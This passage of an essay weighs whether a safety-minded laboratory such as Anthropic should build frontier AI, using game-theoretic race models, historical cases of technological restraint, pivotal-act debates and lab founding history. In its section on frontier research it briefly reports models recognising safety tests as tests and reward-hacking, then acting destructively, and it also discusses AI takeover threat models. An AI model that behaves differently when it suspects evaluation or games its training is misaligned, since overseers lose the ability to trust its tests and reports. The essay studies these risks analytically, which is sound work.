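Suppose the risk is 20% if others lead and 10% if the careful laboratory leads, and that entering gives it a 30% chance of leading. The gain is 30% of 10 percentage points, or 3 points, so entry reduces the total risk only if d, the risk it adds, is less than 3 points. If d is 1 point, the total risk falls from 20% to 18%. If d is 5 points, it rises to 22%, even though the laboratory is twice as safe as its rivals. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the four quantities.

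A company that is very unlikely to lead can do harm even if it means well. If s were 5% instead of 30%, the gain would fall to half a point, and a small amount of extra speed would cancel it. The gain also disappears if the company takes the lead from one that is just as careful.

However, the inequality leaves out any good the company does without leading. If its example makes the others safer by 2 points even when it stays behind them, the 70% chance of staying behind adds 1.4 points, for a total gain of 4.4. This makes entry look better but weakens the case for trying to be first.

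A company already at the frontier faces a different decision, because stopping will not undo any acceleration its arrival caused. It should compare the risk if it continues with the risk if it stops, so d would cover only the further acceleration. Someone could consistently think that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would also be a mistake.

### Would others build it anyway?

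In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that its creation was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor, or perhaps even once they mastered fire. One company holding back would delay it very little, he argues, because its rivals would build it almost as quickly. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he sees no way to persuade them to stop.

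The replacement argument holds that abstaining from building powerful AI achieves nothing because someone else will build it. This requires that someone else build it almost as soon, not just eventually, and the examples of fire and transistors have little bearing on timing. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei himself as saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. So to show that one company's withdrawal would be pointless, he has to show that it would delay powerful AI by almost no time.

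How much time a halt would gain may depend on how many companies are at the frontier. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate it and that the others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, a halt by both companies could gain a good deal of time. A halt by one would gain less, since the other could carry on, though with less reason to hurry.

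People have held back dangerous technologies before, which is the most direct reply to the inevitability argument. Nate Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, gives several examples. After a public outcry over fallout, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. In 1967 they agreed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s while they worked out safety guidelines, and many countries banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep.

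The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, is especially relevant to the building strategy. Sharpe says it helped that the United States had already halted its own offensive programme without waiting for other countries. One country gave up its place in a race, and the others did not carry on as before, at least officially. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme, Biopreparat, in breach of the treaty.

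Sharpe acknowledges that these cases differ greatly from AI. The 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground but did not end weapons development. Biological weapons and atmospheric tests offered no profits, and a nuclear-armed satellite is fairly easy to detect. Useful and dangerous AI, however, rely on the same chips and algorithms. Many of the agreements date from 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good period for cooperation. He adds that Tokugawa Japan tried to hold back technology alone and fell behind.

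These cases refute the idea that people build whatever they can build. Even very useful inventions can go undeveloped for years. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of people a year. However, none of the cases shows people giving up something that investors already valued in the trillions of dollars, so they suggest that restraint is possible without suggesting that it is likely.

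Sharpe's recommendation is milder than his title suggests. In 2025 he thought a pause on all frontier AI was neither feasible nor yet warranted, and preferred to build agreement on which warning signs should trigger one. In the meantime, he would have companies build tools, following a scheme from Anthony Aguirre in which an AI may have at most two of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Companies could then meet the demand for cures and useful software without building systems that could take over, which weakens the argument that such systems are inevitable. But this distinction has become harder to maintain. Sharpe classed language models as intelligent and general but not as agents that plan. By early 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

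### Rivals, China and the odds

Sharpe quotes Katja Grace, a researcher who favours taking a slowdown seriously, on the charge that restraint is anti-progress. She replies that if AGI is very likely to destroy the world, it is about as bad as a technology can be. Nobody has to race to build such a technology. Whether two developers are in a race depends on how dangerous they think AGI is.

A simple game shows this. Suppose there are two developers, and one that builds powerful AI alone gains 10 units while the other loses 10. If both build, neither gains an advantage. If anyone builds, there is a 20% chance of a takeover, which costs each of them 50 units. The expected results for one developer are:

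| | The rival abstains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| It builds | −2 | −10 |
| It abstains | 0 | −18 |

If the rival is building, the developer does better to build too, since −10 is better than −18. Anthropic believes it is in this situation. But if the rival abstains, the developer does better to abstain as well. Once both have stopped, neither has a reason to start again first, so they need good information about each other more than they need force.

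If the risk of takeover falls to 10%, building alone is worth +4, and each developer will build regardless of what the other does. The change happens at a risk of one in six, or about 17%, though all of these values are made up. A real agreement would also have to cover people with very different beliefs. A developer who puts the risk at 1% will want to build even if everyone else has stopped, and one such developer may be enough to cause a takeover.

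People often make a similar argument about China. Amodei says authoritarian states would keep building AI because it is so valuable and nobody could enforce a halt. He proposes instead to slow them for a few years by denying them advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Democracies could then use that time to build more carefully, while the law restrained the race among their own companies.

The politics of 2026 give him some support. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. It is reasonable to read a plan that combines a slowdown with cutting China off from chips that way. But Alberto also thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead by slowing down. If so, fear of China is a poor reason for American companies to keep their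 present pace. And if the worry is an AI that nobody controls, it matters little which country builds it.

Verification is probably the harder problem. Anthropic points out that developers can conceal a training run far more easily than a missile silo, and that whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Countries have built systems to verify treaties before, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Anthropic says these took decades. It plans to research how such checks could work for AI, since its own willingness to pause depends on them.

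### Why a careful leader might not be safer

The inequality above assumes that the careful laboratory halves the risk by leading, and the reasons for expecting this need scrutiny. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how much they learn about what is going on inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

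This argument is convincing for many of the dangers of current models. For example, whether a model helps somebody make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards. It is less clear that the argument holds for recursive self-improvement. The Mint columnist asks why such a process would be any safer for having started at Anthropic, and complains that Amodei never explains how racing harder would help.

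Anthropic says that what happens to alignment under recursive self-improvement is one of the things it is least certain about. The models might be aligned well enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to stop if they cannot find any. Alternatively, the rare misbehaviour of today's models might compound as each generation builds the next, until people lose control. Anthropic adds that it may be impossible to build tools to tell which of these is happening.

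A careful company could still improve the odds at the start by checking the first system in the chain more thoroughly. After that, its good intentions would matter only as long as its staff could keep up. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and the company says that human review has become a bottleneck. A company that insisted on reading everything would have to go slowly, and if its nearest rival were two months behind, it could do so for only about two months before losing its lead. It would therefore have to race to build a lead large enough to give it time for caution.

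The benefit of a careful leader also depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's 2023 statement describes three kinds of scenario. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods largely work and catastrophe is unlikely whoever leads. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a lot of research can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system more intelligent than people, so the company says "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

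Suppose the optimistic scenario has a 45% probability, the intermediate one 50% and the pessimistic one 5%. Takeover never happens in the optimistic scenario and always happens in the pessimistic one. In the intermediate scenario, the risk is 30% with a careless leader and 10% with a careful one. The total risk is then 20% with a careless leader and 10% with a careful one, as in the earlier example, and the whole difference comes from the intermediate scenario.

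Suppose instead that the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios swap probabilities and the optimistic one barely changes, giving 5% intermediate, 50% pessimistic and 45% optimistic. The totals become 51.5% and 50.5%. Putting the careful company in the lead now lowers the total by only one percentage point, and a 30% chance of leading lowers it by only 0.3 points. So the more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the weaker this argument for building becomes. Soares is close to this position, since he expects almost any superintelligence built soon to be fatal.

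Anthropic said in 2023 that if it recognised it was in the pessimistic scenario, its job would be to collect evidence that safety methods do not work and to sound the alarm, so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. This partly answers the charge that nothing could ever make the company stop. But Anthropic also warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, the evidence that the company should not have built a system might come from that system.

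The argument also assumes that a careful company will stay careful once it leads. In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak finds the 2023 statement unpersuasive because it hardly discusses anyone's incentives. He says that founders, funders, employees and the company itself would all have enormous reasons to go faster, and that a claim that they will resist needs a long defence. If he is right, r_c could rise towards r_o as the money grows.

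### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need to work on the largest models. It says that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some of the worst dangers may appear only near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how a method changes as models grow, and that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing proof. The company says that paying to use somebody else's model is not enough, because researchers need to change how a model learns and examine its internal workings.

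Some later results support this argument. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of its safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it treated a test as real, its behaviour got worse. A laboratory that worked only with much weaker models might never have found this flaw in its tests.

In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it would help them understand the environments. They used real production training environments, which outsiders can't normally access.

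Frontier models can also do some of the safety research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. That failure is a reason to test on full-scale models. However, a model that speeds up safety research in this way is likely to speed up other AI research too.

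None of this shows that safety researchers need ever stronger models right now. Amodei calls the current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. If he is right, researchers could spend years studying them and lack the time to do it. Defenders of building frontier AI can answer that the frontier will advance anyway, and that insights from this year's models may not hold for next year's. The research argument for stronger models then depends on the claim that this advance is inevitable, because if everyone paused, researchers would already have plenty to study.

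Safety researchers' need for frontier models does not mean that their employer has to lead. A company slightly behind the leader would have models nearly as strong. Governments could also require laboratories to give outsiders access to their models. Amodei has proposed that every frontier company give a team of independent evaluators ongoing access, like that of employees, to check the company's practices. Safety researchers could work under a similar arrangement. Anthropic answered, at least in 2023, that research is not enough, because somebody also has to build an organisation that can put the results into real systems quickly.

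### Influence over rivals and laws

The "race to the top" relies on companies copying each other. Amodei describes one way this works in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

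A race to the top works only if the company can attract talented people, who come partly to work on the best models. Mowshowitz objects that a company can race to the top from second place, and that racing for the lead encourages everyone else to race to superintelligence. He also thinks the "top" Anthropic is aiming for is badly inadequate. If rivals copied all of its practices and those practices could not control a superintelligence, the whole industry would be following the same inadequate plan.

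Laws could bind companies that would not follow another developer's safety example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now wants binding rules for AI like those for aircraft, with compulsory outside testing and a government power to block or reverse a release. He says Anthropic intends to spend substantial money supporting its proposals. A leading developer can offer lawmakers expertise and show by its own success that a safety rule does not ruin a business, but it also has a financial interest in what the rules say. Whether developers have influenced laws in this way is a question for the historical record.

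Anthropic argues that it would give up much of this by stopping. A pause by one laboratory could begin at once, it says, but would accomplish much less than a joint one, because it would change who was in the lead without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. This may underestimate how much attention a halt would draw, since even one researcher's resignation drew an enormous amount. A company worth trillions of dollars that stopped building its main product and published its reasons would give governments stronger evidence of danger than any essay could. But it could do this only once, and if nobody followed, it would have much less to offer afterwards.

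### The pivotal act

A careful company could lead the race, align its own AI perfectly and still not prevent a takeover, because a careless rival might build a dangerous system a year later. Amodei accepts that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices. He also doubts that good AIs could always defend people against bad ones, because some technologies favour the attacker. Suppose that after the careful company succeeds, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody else builds an AI that takes over. The chance of a takeover within ten years is then about 40%. Leading helps in the long run only if the leader reduces that yearly risk.

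The most drastic way for the leading developer to prevent dangerous AI is a pivotal act, in which it would use its own AI to shut down everyone else's dangerous projects, whether or not they agreed. In 2022 Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He meant this as a rough indication of how powerful the AI would have to be, not as a plan.

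He thought such an act was necessary because he expected gentler measures to fail. A leader could publish a safe way of building AI, but rivals might ignore it if it was slower or cost more. The leader could warn governments, but they might argue about the warning until the next developer had caught up. A perfectly safe but weak AI would not change this. This is in one respect the strongest form of the building strategy, because it explains how being first would protect people from whoever came second.

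A pivotal act also requires the most dangerous kind of AI. A system that could disable all rivals' chips against their governments' will would be able to take over the world. It would almost certainly count as superintelligence under Sobel's bill. Its makers would have to be right about its goals, and everyone else would have to trust the makers, who would hold enormous power even if all went well. Whether or not anyone has the right to do this, a small mistake in alignment could cause the takeover that the act was meant to prevent.

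Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who takes the risk of extinction seriously, objected in 2022 that a laboratory does harm even by planning to shut down its rivals by force. Those rivals and their governments have good reason to fear it, and they may rush to build powerful AI first or refuse to share safety research with it. The plan could also damage trust inside the laboratory, because the staff would be helping a few leaders impose their will on the world.

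Critch also thought the argument for a pivotal act was incomplete, because even if somebody has to stop dangerous AI projects, it does not follow that the first laboratory to build powerful AI has to do so alone. The laboratory could demonstrate the danger and help governments write and enforce rules, leaving the use of force to institutions that already have some authority to use it. The result would be much the same, but it would come from many people's decisions.

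The reply is that ordinary politics may be too slow. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He is arguing for faster legislation, not for a pivotal act. But someone who thought legislation could never be fast enough might conclude that the leading laboratory would have to act alone.

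That conclusion depends on how long both alignment and politics take. If governments need five years to agree on a halt and researchers need ten to build an AI that anyone could trust with a pivotal act, the pivotal act is the slower option. It is faster only if researchers can solve alignment before governments can agree, and Hubinger's view that Anthropic is not clearly on track gives little reason to expect that. Yudkowsky and Soares are even less hopeful about alignment in the near future, and they now want governments to stop the race.

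## How the strategy can increase the danger it is meant to prevent

The inequality for a single laboratory holds the other laboratories' behavior fixed. But any laboratory that considers itself careful can accept the argument for building, and several may accept it at once. If each then makes the others hurry, together they may create the race that each joined to make safer.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls a theory about what to do "self-defeating" if it fails by its own standards. A theory is directly individually self-defeating if someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve its aims less well than if they had not. It is directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve the aims it gives each person less well than if nobody had. When the sea is overfished, for example, each fisherman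 may do better by trying to catch more, but they all do worse if they all try.

Critics of the building strategy mainly argue that joining the frontier looks sensible to each careful laboratory, but raises the risk for everyone when many join. This is a different charge from saying that a single careful laboratory raises the risk by joining.

This charge does not quite fit Parfit's definition. He shows that a theory cannot be directly collectively self-defeating if it gives everyone the same aim, because people who jointly produce the best outcome have each done what the theory asks. In *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, Budolfson (2024) disputes the wider claim that morality can never fail in this way. But even on Parfit's view, people with the same aim can end up with a bad outcome that none of them can improve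 alone. Suppose two laboratories care only about the total risk of takeover, which is 20% if both build, 22% if only one does and 5% if neither does. If both are building, either would raise the risk by stopping alone, although both would prefer that neither built.

The strategy can backfire even if everyone is sincere. It can also backfire because laboratories care about who builds the AI as well as how safe it is, or because they wrongly believe they are safer than the others.

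### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which n teams that care who wins compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first.

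The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is an equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/μ. The cost is an extra disaster risk of ε, which matters only if that team wins, so the expected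 cost is ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). If μ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety and there is no risk.

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team gives up half of its safety and the risk is 50%. With four teams, the risk is 75%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 50% for four. Raising μ also lowers the risk, because cutting corners helps a team less when differences in skill are large.

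It therefore matters whether winning an AI race would let one developer dominate the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that it would. If they are right, losing is less terrible than the racing developers think, and those developers have less reason to give up safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows either's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak gives up safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front.

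More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can lower the risk if a developer gains little by cutting corners. When each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win. With an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3% when cutting corners gives little advantage (μ = 5), but raises it from 56% to 72% when it gives more (μ = 1).

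All the teams in the model have the same enmity, so none of them is a careful entrant of the kind Anthropic wants to be. A team with no enmity would choose complete safety, but this would lower its score by a full point. If μ is less than 1, even the most skilled team of this kind would have to give up some of that safety to beat a team that took no precautions.

### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for every team. In *To regulate or not*, a 2019 model of a race with many rounds, the unsafe developer itself suffers the setback and loses what it has gained. This becomes more likely the more often it ignores safety, so each developer has a selfish reason to be careful. The model may describe product failures and lawsuits quite well, but it does not describe a takeover, which would harm a careful laboratory as much as the careless one that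 caused it.

A new laboratory may increase the danger even if it only hires people and rents chips that others would have used. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026), splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

How much a developer gains by racing also depends on luck. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between a race and a moratorium, and argues that self-interest could lead them to choose the moratorium. In its main case, a country that races gives up 15% of full safety to gain speed. If technological uncertainty is low (0.15 on the model's scale), a country that races while an equal rival pauses wins 73% of the time. If uncertainty is ten times higher, it wins only about 52% of the time, so it gives up safety for little advantage.

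### Four laboratories that each think they are the safest

Suppose the risk of takeover is 20%, and four new laboratories are deciding whether to enter. Each thinks it has a 30% chance of leading and would halve the risk if it led, so it expects to lower the risk by 3 percentage points. It also expects its entry to add 2 points by making everyone hurry. Each laboratory therefore enters, believing that this lowers the total risk by 1 point.

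If none of the four laboratories is safer than the developers already at the frontier, nothing offsets the added risk, and the total rises to 20 + 4 × 2 = 28%. Each laboratory reasoned correctly from false beliefs. They could not all have been right about their chances of leading, because only one laboratory can lead and four chances of 30% add up to 120%.

If the four laboratories are right that each of them would halve the risk, and one of them is certain to lead, the total is 10 + 8 = 18%, slightly better than before. If there is only a 50% chance that one of them leads, the total is 23%. With these numbers, the strategy lowers the risk only if that chance is above 80%.

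Above all, this assumes that an entry adds as much danger whether it comes first or fourth. The first new competitor might frighten the others far more than the fourth. If each entry adds half as much as the one before, the four add 3.75 points and the total is 23.75%. The additions could also grow, for example if a crowded field makes an agreement harder to reach. If the four entries add 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, the total is 34%. Like the inequality, the example leaves out any good that an entrant does without leading.

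A developer that believes it is safer can race harder as a result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) shows this with a model of two developers deciding when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets the whole prize, but a misaligned AGI ruins both. Suppose deploying costs 10 units, the AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and each developer loses 100 units if ruined. Deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 37.5 units. But a developer that fears its rival will go first deploys as soon as the prize exceeds 12.5 units. The loss from ruin no longer affects its decision, because it faces the same risk of ruin whoever deploys.

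If a developer also thinks it is safer than its rival, the harm ruin would do becomes a reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's 80%. Going first then seems to avert 10% of that harm, which is 100 units if ruin would do 1,000 units of harm and 1,000 units if it would do 10,000. The developers who fear a catastrophe most therefore race hardest, which Tan calls the "Saviour's Trap". If both developers think they are the safer one, both hurry and at least one is wrong.

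However, the developers in Tan's model compare going first only with letting a rival go first. They don't consider that nobody might deploy, because the race is already under way and the rival accelerates by default. The result therefore depends on the first premise of the argument for building, that others will build anyway. Tan contrasts this model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, of the research organisation RAND, in which the developers choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the benefit of being first. Whether fear of a catastrophe speeds up the race or stops it seems to depend on whether each developer thinks the other can still be persuaded to stop.

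### Safety research that only careful laboratories adopt

Even good safety research might increase the danger if only careful laboratories use it. Suppose researchers invent a test that catches dangerous behaviour but takes time and computing power. If no law requires the test, only the careful laboratories adopt it, and it slows them down. The careless ones then build better models, attract more investment and use those models to speed up their own research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

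Even a short delay could erase a laboratory's lead. A laboratory that spends an extra tenth of its time on tests falls about 2.4 months behind over two years.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that safety slows a company down. Customers want models that do what they ask, so some alignment research makes a product better. Careless laboratories would adopt that research without being forced to, but it would also help them sell more and build faster, which is one of the objections in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*. Safety research may therefore put careful laboratories at a disadvantage if it takes extra time, or speed up every laboratory if it improves their products. This is not a strong argument against all safety research, because a method can make a model much safer and only slightly more profitable. It is a better argument for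 laws that make every laboratory adopt the time-consuming methods, so that they all lose the same 2.4 months.

### Does one laboratory make much difference?

Defenders of building can reply that one participant has little effect on the speed of the race. A commenter under the same essay argues similarly that if a worried researcher turns down a job, the laboratory will hire someone slightly less skilled and less worried, and the work will go on.

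It is harder to say that a whole company has little effect on the race when it is among the leaders. Even if each company's effect is small, their combined effect may not be. Parfit gives the example of two people who shoot a third at the same time, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made a difference, given what the other did, but together they killed him. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic might each be right that the race would continue without it, and still together be the reason there is a race.

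Another reply is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in AI capability. Commenters quote the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as suggesting that if powerful AI comes later, it may also arrive faster, because the supply of computing power and other inputs that now limit it could keep growing in the meantime. If the supply of computing power doubled every year during a three-year pause, the first developer to resume could train with eight times as much. Its AI might then pass through several stages of capability before anyone had studied them.

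The rebuttal is that chipmakers expand because AI companies buy everything they can make, so a pause by all the large buyers would also slow the growth in computing power. A pause by one company might not, since its rivals could buy the chips instead. The danger of a jump is therefore mostly a reason to limit computing power during a joint pause, so that whoever resumes cannot use it all at once.

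80,000 Hours also suggests that moving faster could keep less cautious projects from entering the field. But according to the essay, all three leading laboratories can use this argument, and probably do, while competing with one another.

Some safety researchers outside Anthropic still think its effect has been good. One, who used to work at MIRI, has written that it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, and that the world would probably be worse if its staff had resisted more. The same researcher thinks Anthropic's leaders were either dishonest or bad at predicting their own behaviour when they discussed whether they would push it. This is evidence that the defence does not come only from people with Anthropic shares. But it is one person's judgement about what would have happened if Anthropic had held back, which nobody can observe.

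### Stopping if the others stop

If developers are racing because each expects the others to continue, a credible promise to stop together could end the race. In the earlier game with a 20% risk of takeover, each developer does best to copy the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

How sure must a developer be that its rival will stop before it is willing to stop too? With the payoffs from that game, the answer depends on the risk:

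| Risk of takeover if anyone builds | Confidence needed that the rival will stop |
|---|---|
| 17% (one in six) | 100% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 30% |

Developers who think the risk is 40% could stop on a rival's fairly unreliable promise, but those who think it is 20% would need good evidence that the rival was keeping its word.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a similar case with different payoffs. Two developers who are always safe earn 59 each, and a safe one facing an unsafe rival earns 5.4. An unsafe developer earns 121.6 against a safe rival and 68 against another unsafe one, unless it has a setback and loses everything. Both developers choose to be unsafe if the chance of a setback is below about 52%, and safe if it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, each developer does best by matching what it expects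 the other to do, so they could settle on both being safe or both being unsafe.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work, because they don't reduce the winner's prize, and proposes making the winner share it. In the earlier game, if the only builder gained 5 units instead of 10 and its rival lost 5, mutual restraint would be stable at any risk above about 9%, rather than only above 17%. Tan also suggests that developers post a large sum in advance and lose it if they deploy an AGI without independent certification.

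The wording of the promise matters too. If every company says it will slow down once the others have slowed down, they may all wait forever. Parfit describes a better form, in which each person promises to act provided everyone else makes the same promise. Once the last person has promised, they are all bound. He adds that this works only if people can trust each other to keep promises, and that unanimity is hard to get in a large group. A few frontier laboratories are more likely to reach unanimity than thousands of fishermen, but a single refusal could stop the agreement.

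Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield wrote about cooperation between AI developers in 2019 without using a formal model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses one to study when companies that care only about profit would slow down without being forced. In the model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from a full pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises steadily, but more slowly than the AI of a firm going at full speed. Whenever the better AI is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

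If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping to the safe pace are equilibria. In one example from this range, two equal firms do about 16% better by both keeping to the safe pace than by racing. But if a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced throughout.

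Fudenberg and Koh's result differs from Tan's because their leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, whereas Tan's developer expects its rival to deploy regardless. They also find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, so safety research can help even if it doesn't immediately make any one laboratory's AI safer. However, their firms have a fixed top speed, which rules out the sudden jump that some people fear after a pause. When one firm is ahead, restraint in their model also means letting the other catch up, which would be hard to accept for a company whose strategy depends on leading.

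The agreement also depends on how quickly each firm can see what the other is doing. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, it can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for intermediate risks, restraint lasts only if this delay is short enough. The delay firms can tolerate depends on the risk. In a simple version of their model where intermediate risks range from 0.5 to 1, firms can tolerate a delay about twenty times longer at a risk of 0.95 than at 0.55, because cheating is less attractive when it is more likely to end in disaster.

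Inspectors would therefore have to watch what laboratories train internally, because watching only released products would reveal cheating too late. The independent evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside every frontier company could do this if they had access to unreleased models and could report a breach within days.

This does not necessarily contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose once, cannot respond to each other, and learn how close the race is. Developers in an agreement instead need to know whether a rival has broken it. Inspectors could report that a laboratory was keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how good its models were.

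They would also have to avoid false alarms. In Fudenberg and Koh's simplest agreement, both firms keep to the safe pace until one departs from it, and then both race forever. This threat deters cheating, but it also means that a mistaken report could start a permanent race. If inspectors wrongly reported a breach in 2% of months, the chance of getting through three years without a false alarm would be about 48%. A workable agreement would need a second check before anyone responded to a reported breach, and a milder first response than an all-out race, such as a limited departure from the safe pace that ended once the breach did.

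## What the laboratories have done since 2015

Formal models suggest that developers can make one another hurry even when they all mean well. But supporters of the building strategy think a careful company can reach the frontier, stay careful there, and influence its rivals and the law to become more careful too. Since 2015 both sides have had plenty of evidence to argue over.

### A chain of foundings

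People who feared powerful AI helped found the three leading laboratories, a history Scott Alexander traced in 2022 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, another founder, said that as superintelligence came closer it might be best to pause improvements so that the world's best mathematicians could work out the systems' limits. Alexander suspects DeepMind hoped to gather the talent in one place, under people who cared about safety, so that nobody would need to race.

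Google bought DeepMind in 2014. A year later Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, a non-profit meant as a counterweight to Google. Alexander points out that they could hardly claim to be avoiding a race, because creating a second leading laboratory probably started one. OpenAI later took billions of dollars from Microsoft and stopped sharing its technology openly, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* (2026).

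Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left in December 2020 and founded Anthropic as a more careful alternative. According to Alexander, it soon raised $580 million, mostly from people convinced by its safety pitch.

OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with the technology, and Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI with it. Each new company increased the number of competitors. The strategy's supporters were right that people worried about dangerous AI could build leading companies, but other people with the same worry started most of the companies they now compete with.

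In 2022 Alexander thought that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would take the lead. Neither Facebook nor Salesforce was leading in 2026. Two explanations fit this outcome. The three laboratories may have held such companies back by hiring the best researchers first, which would favour the strategy. Or those companies may never have been close, and the three laboratories were racing against each other, which would count against it.

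### Early warnings

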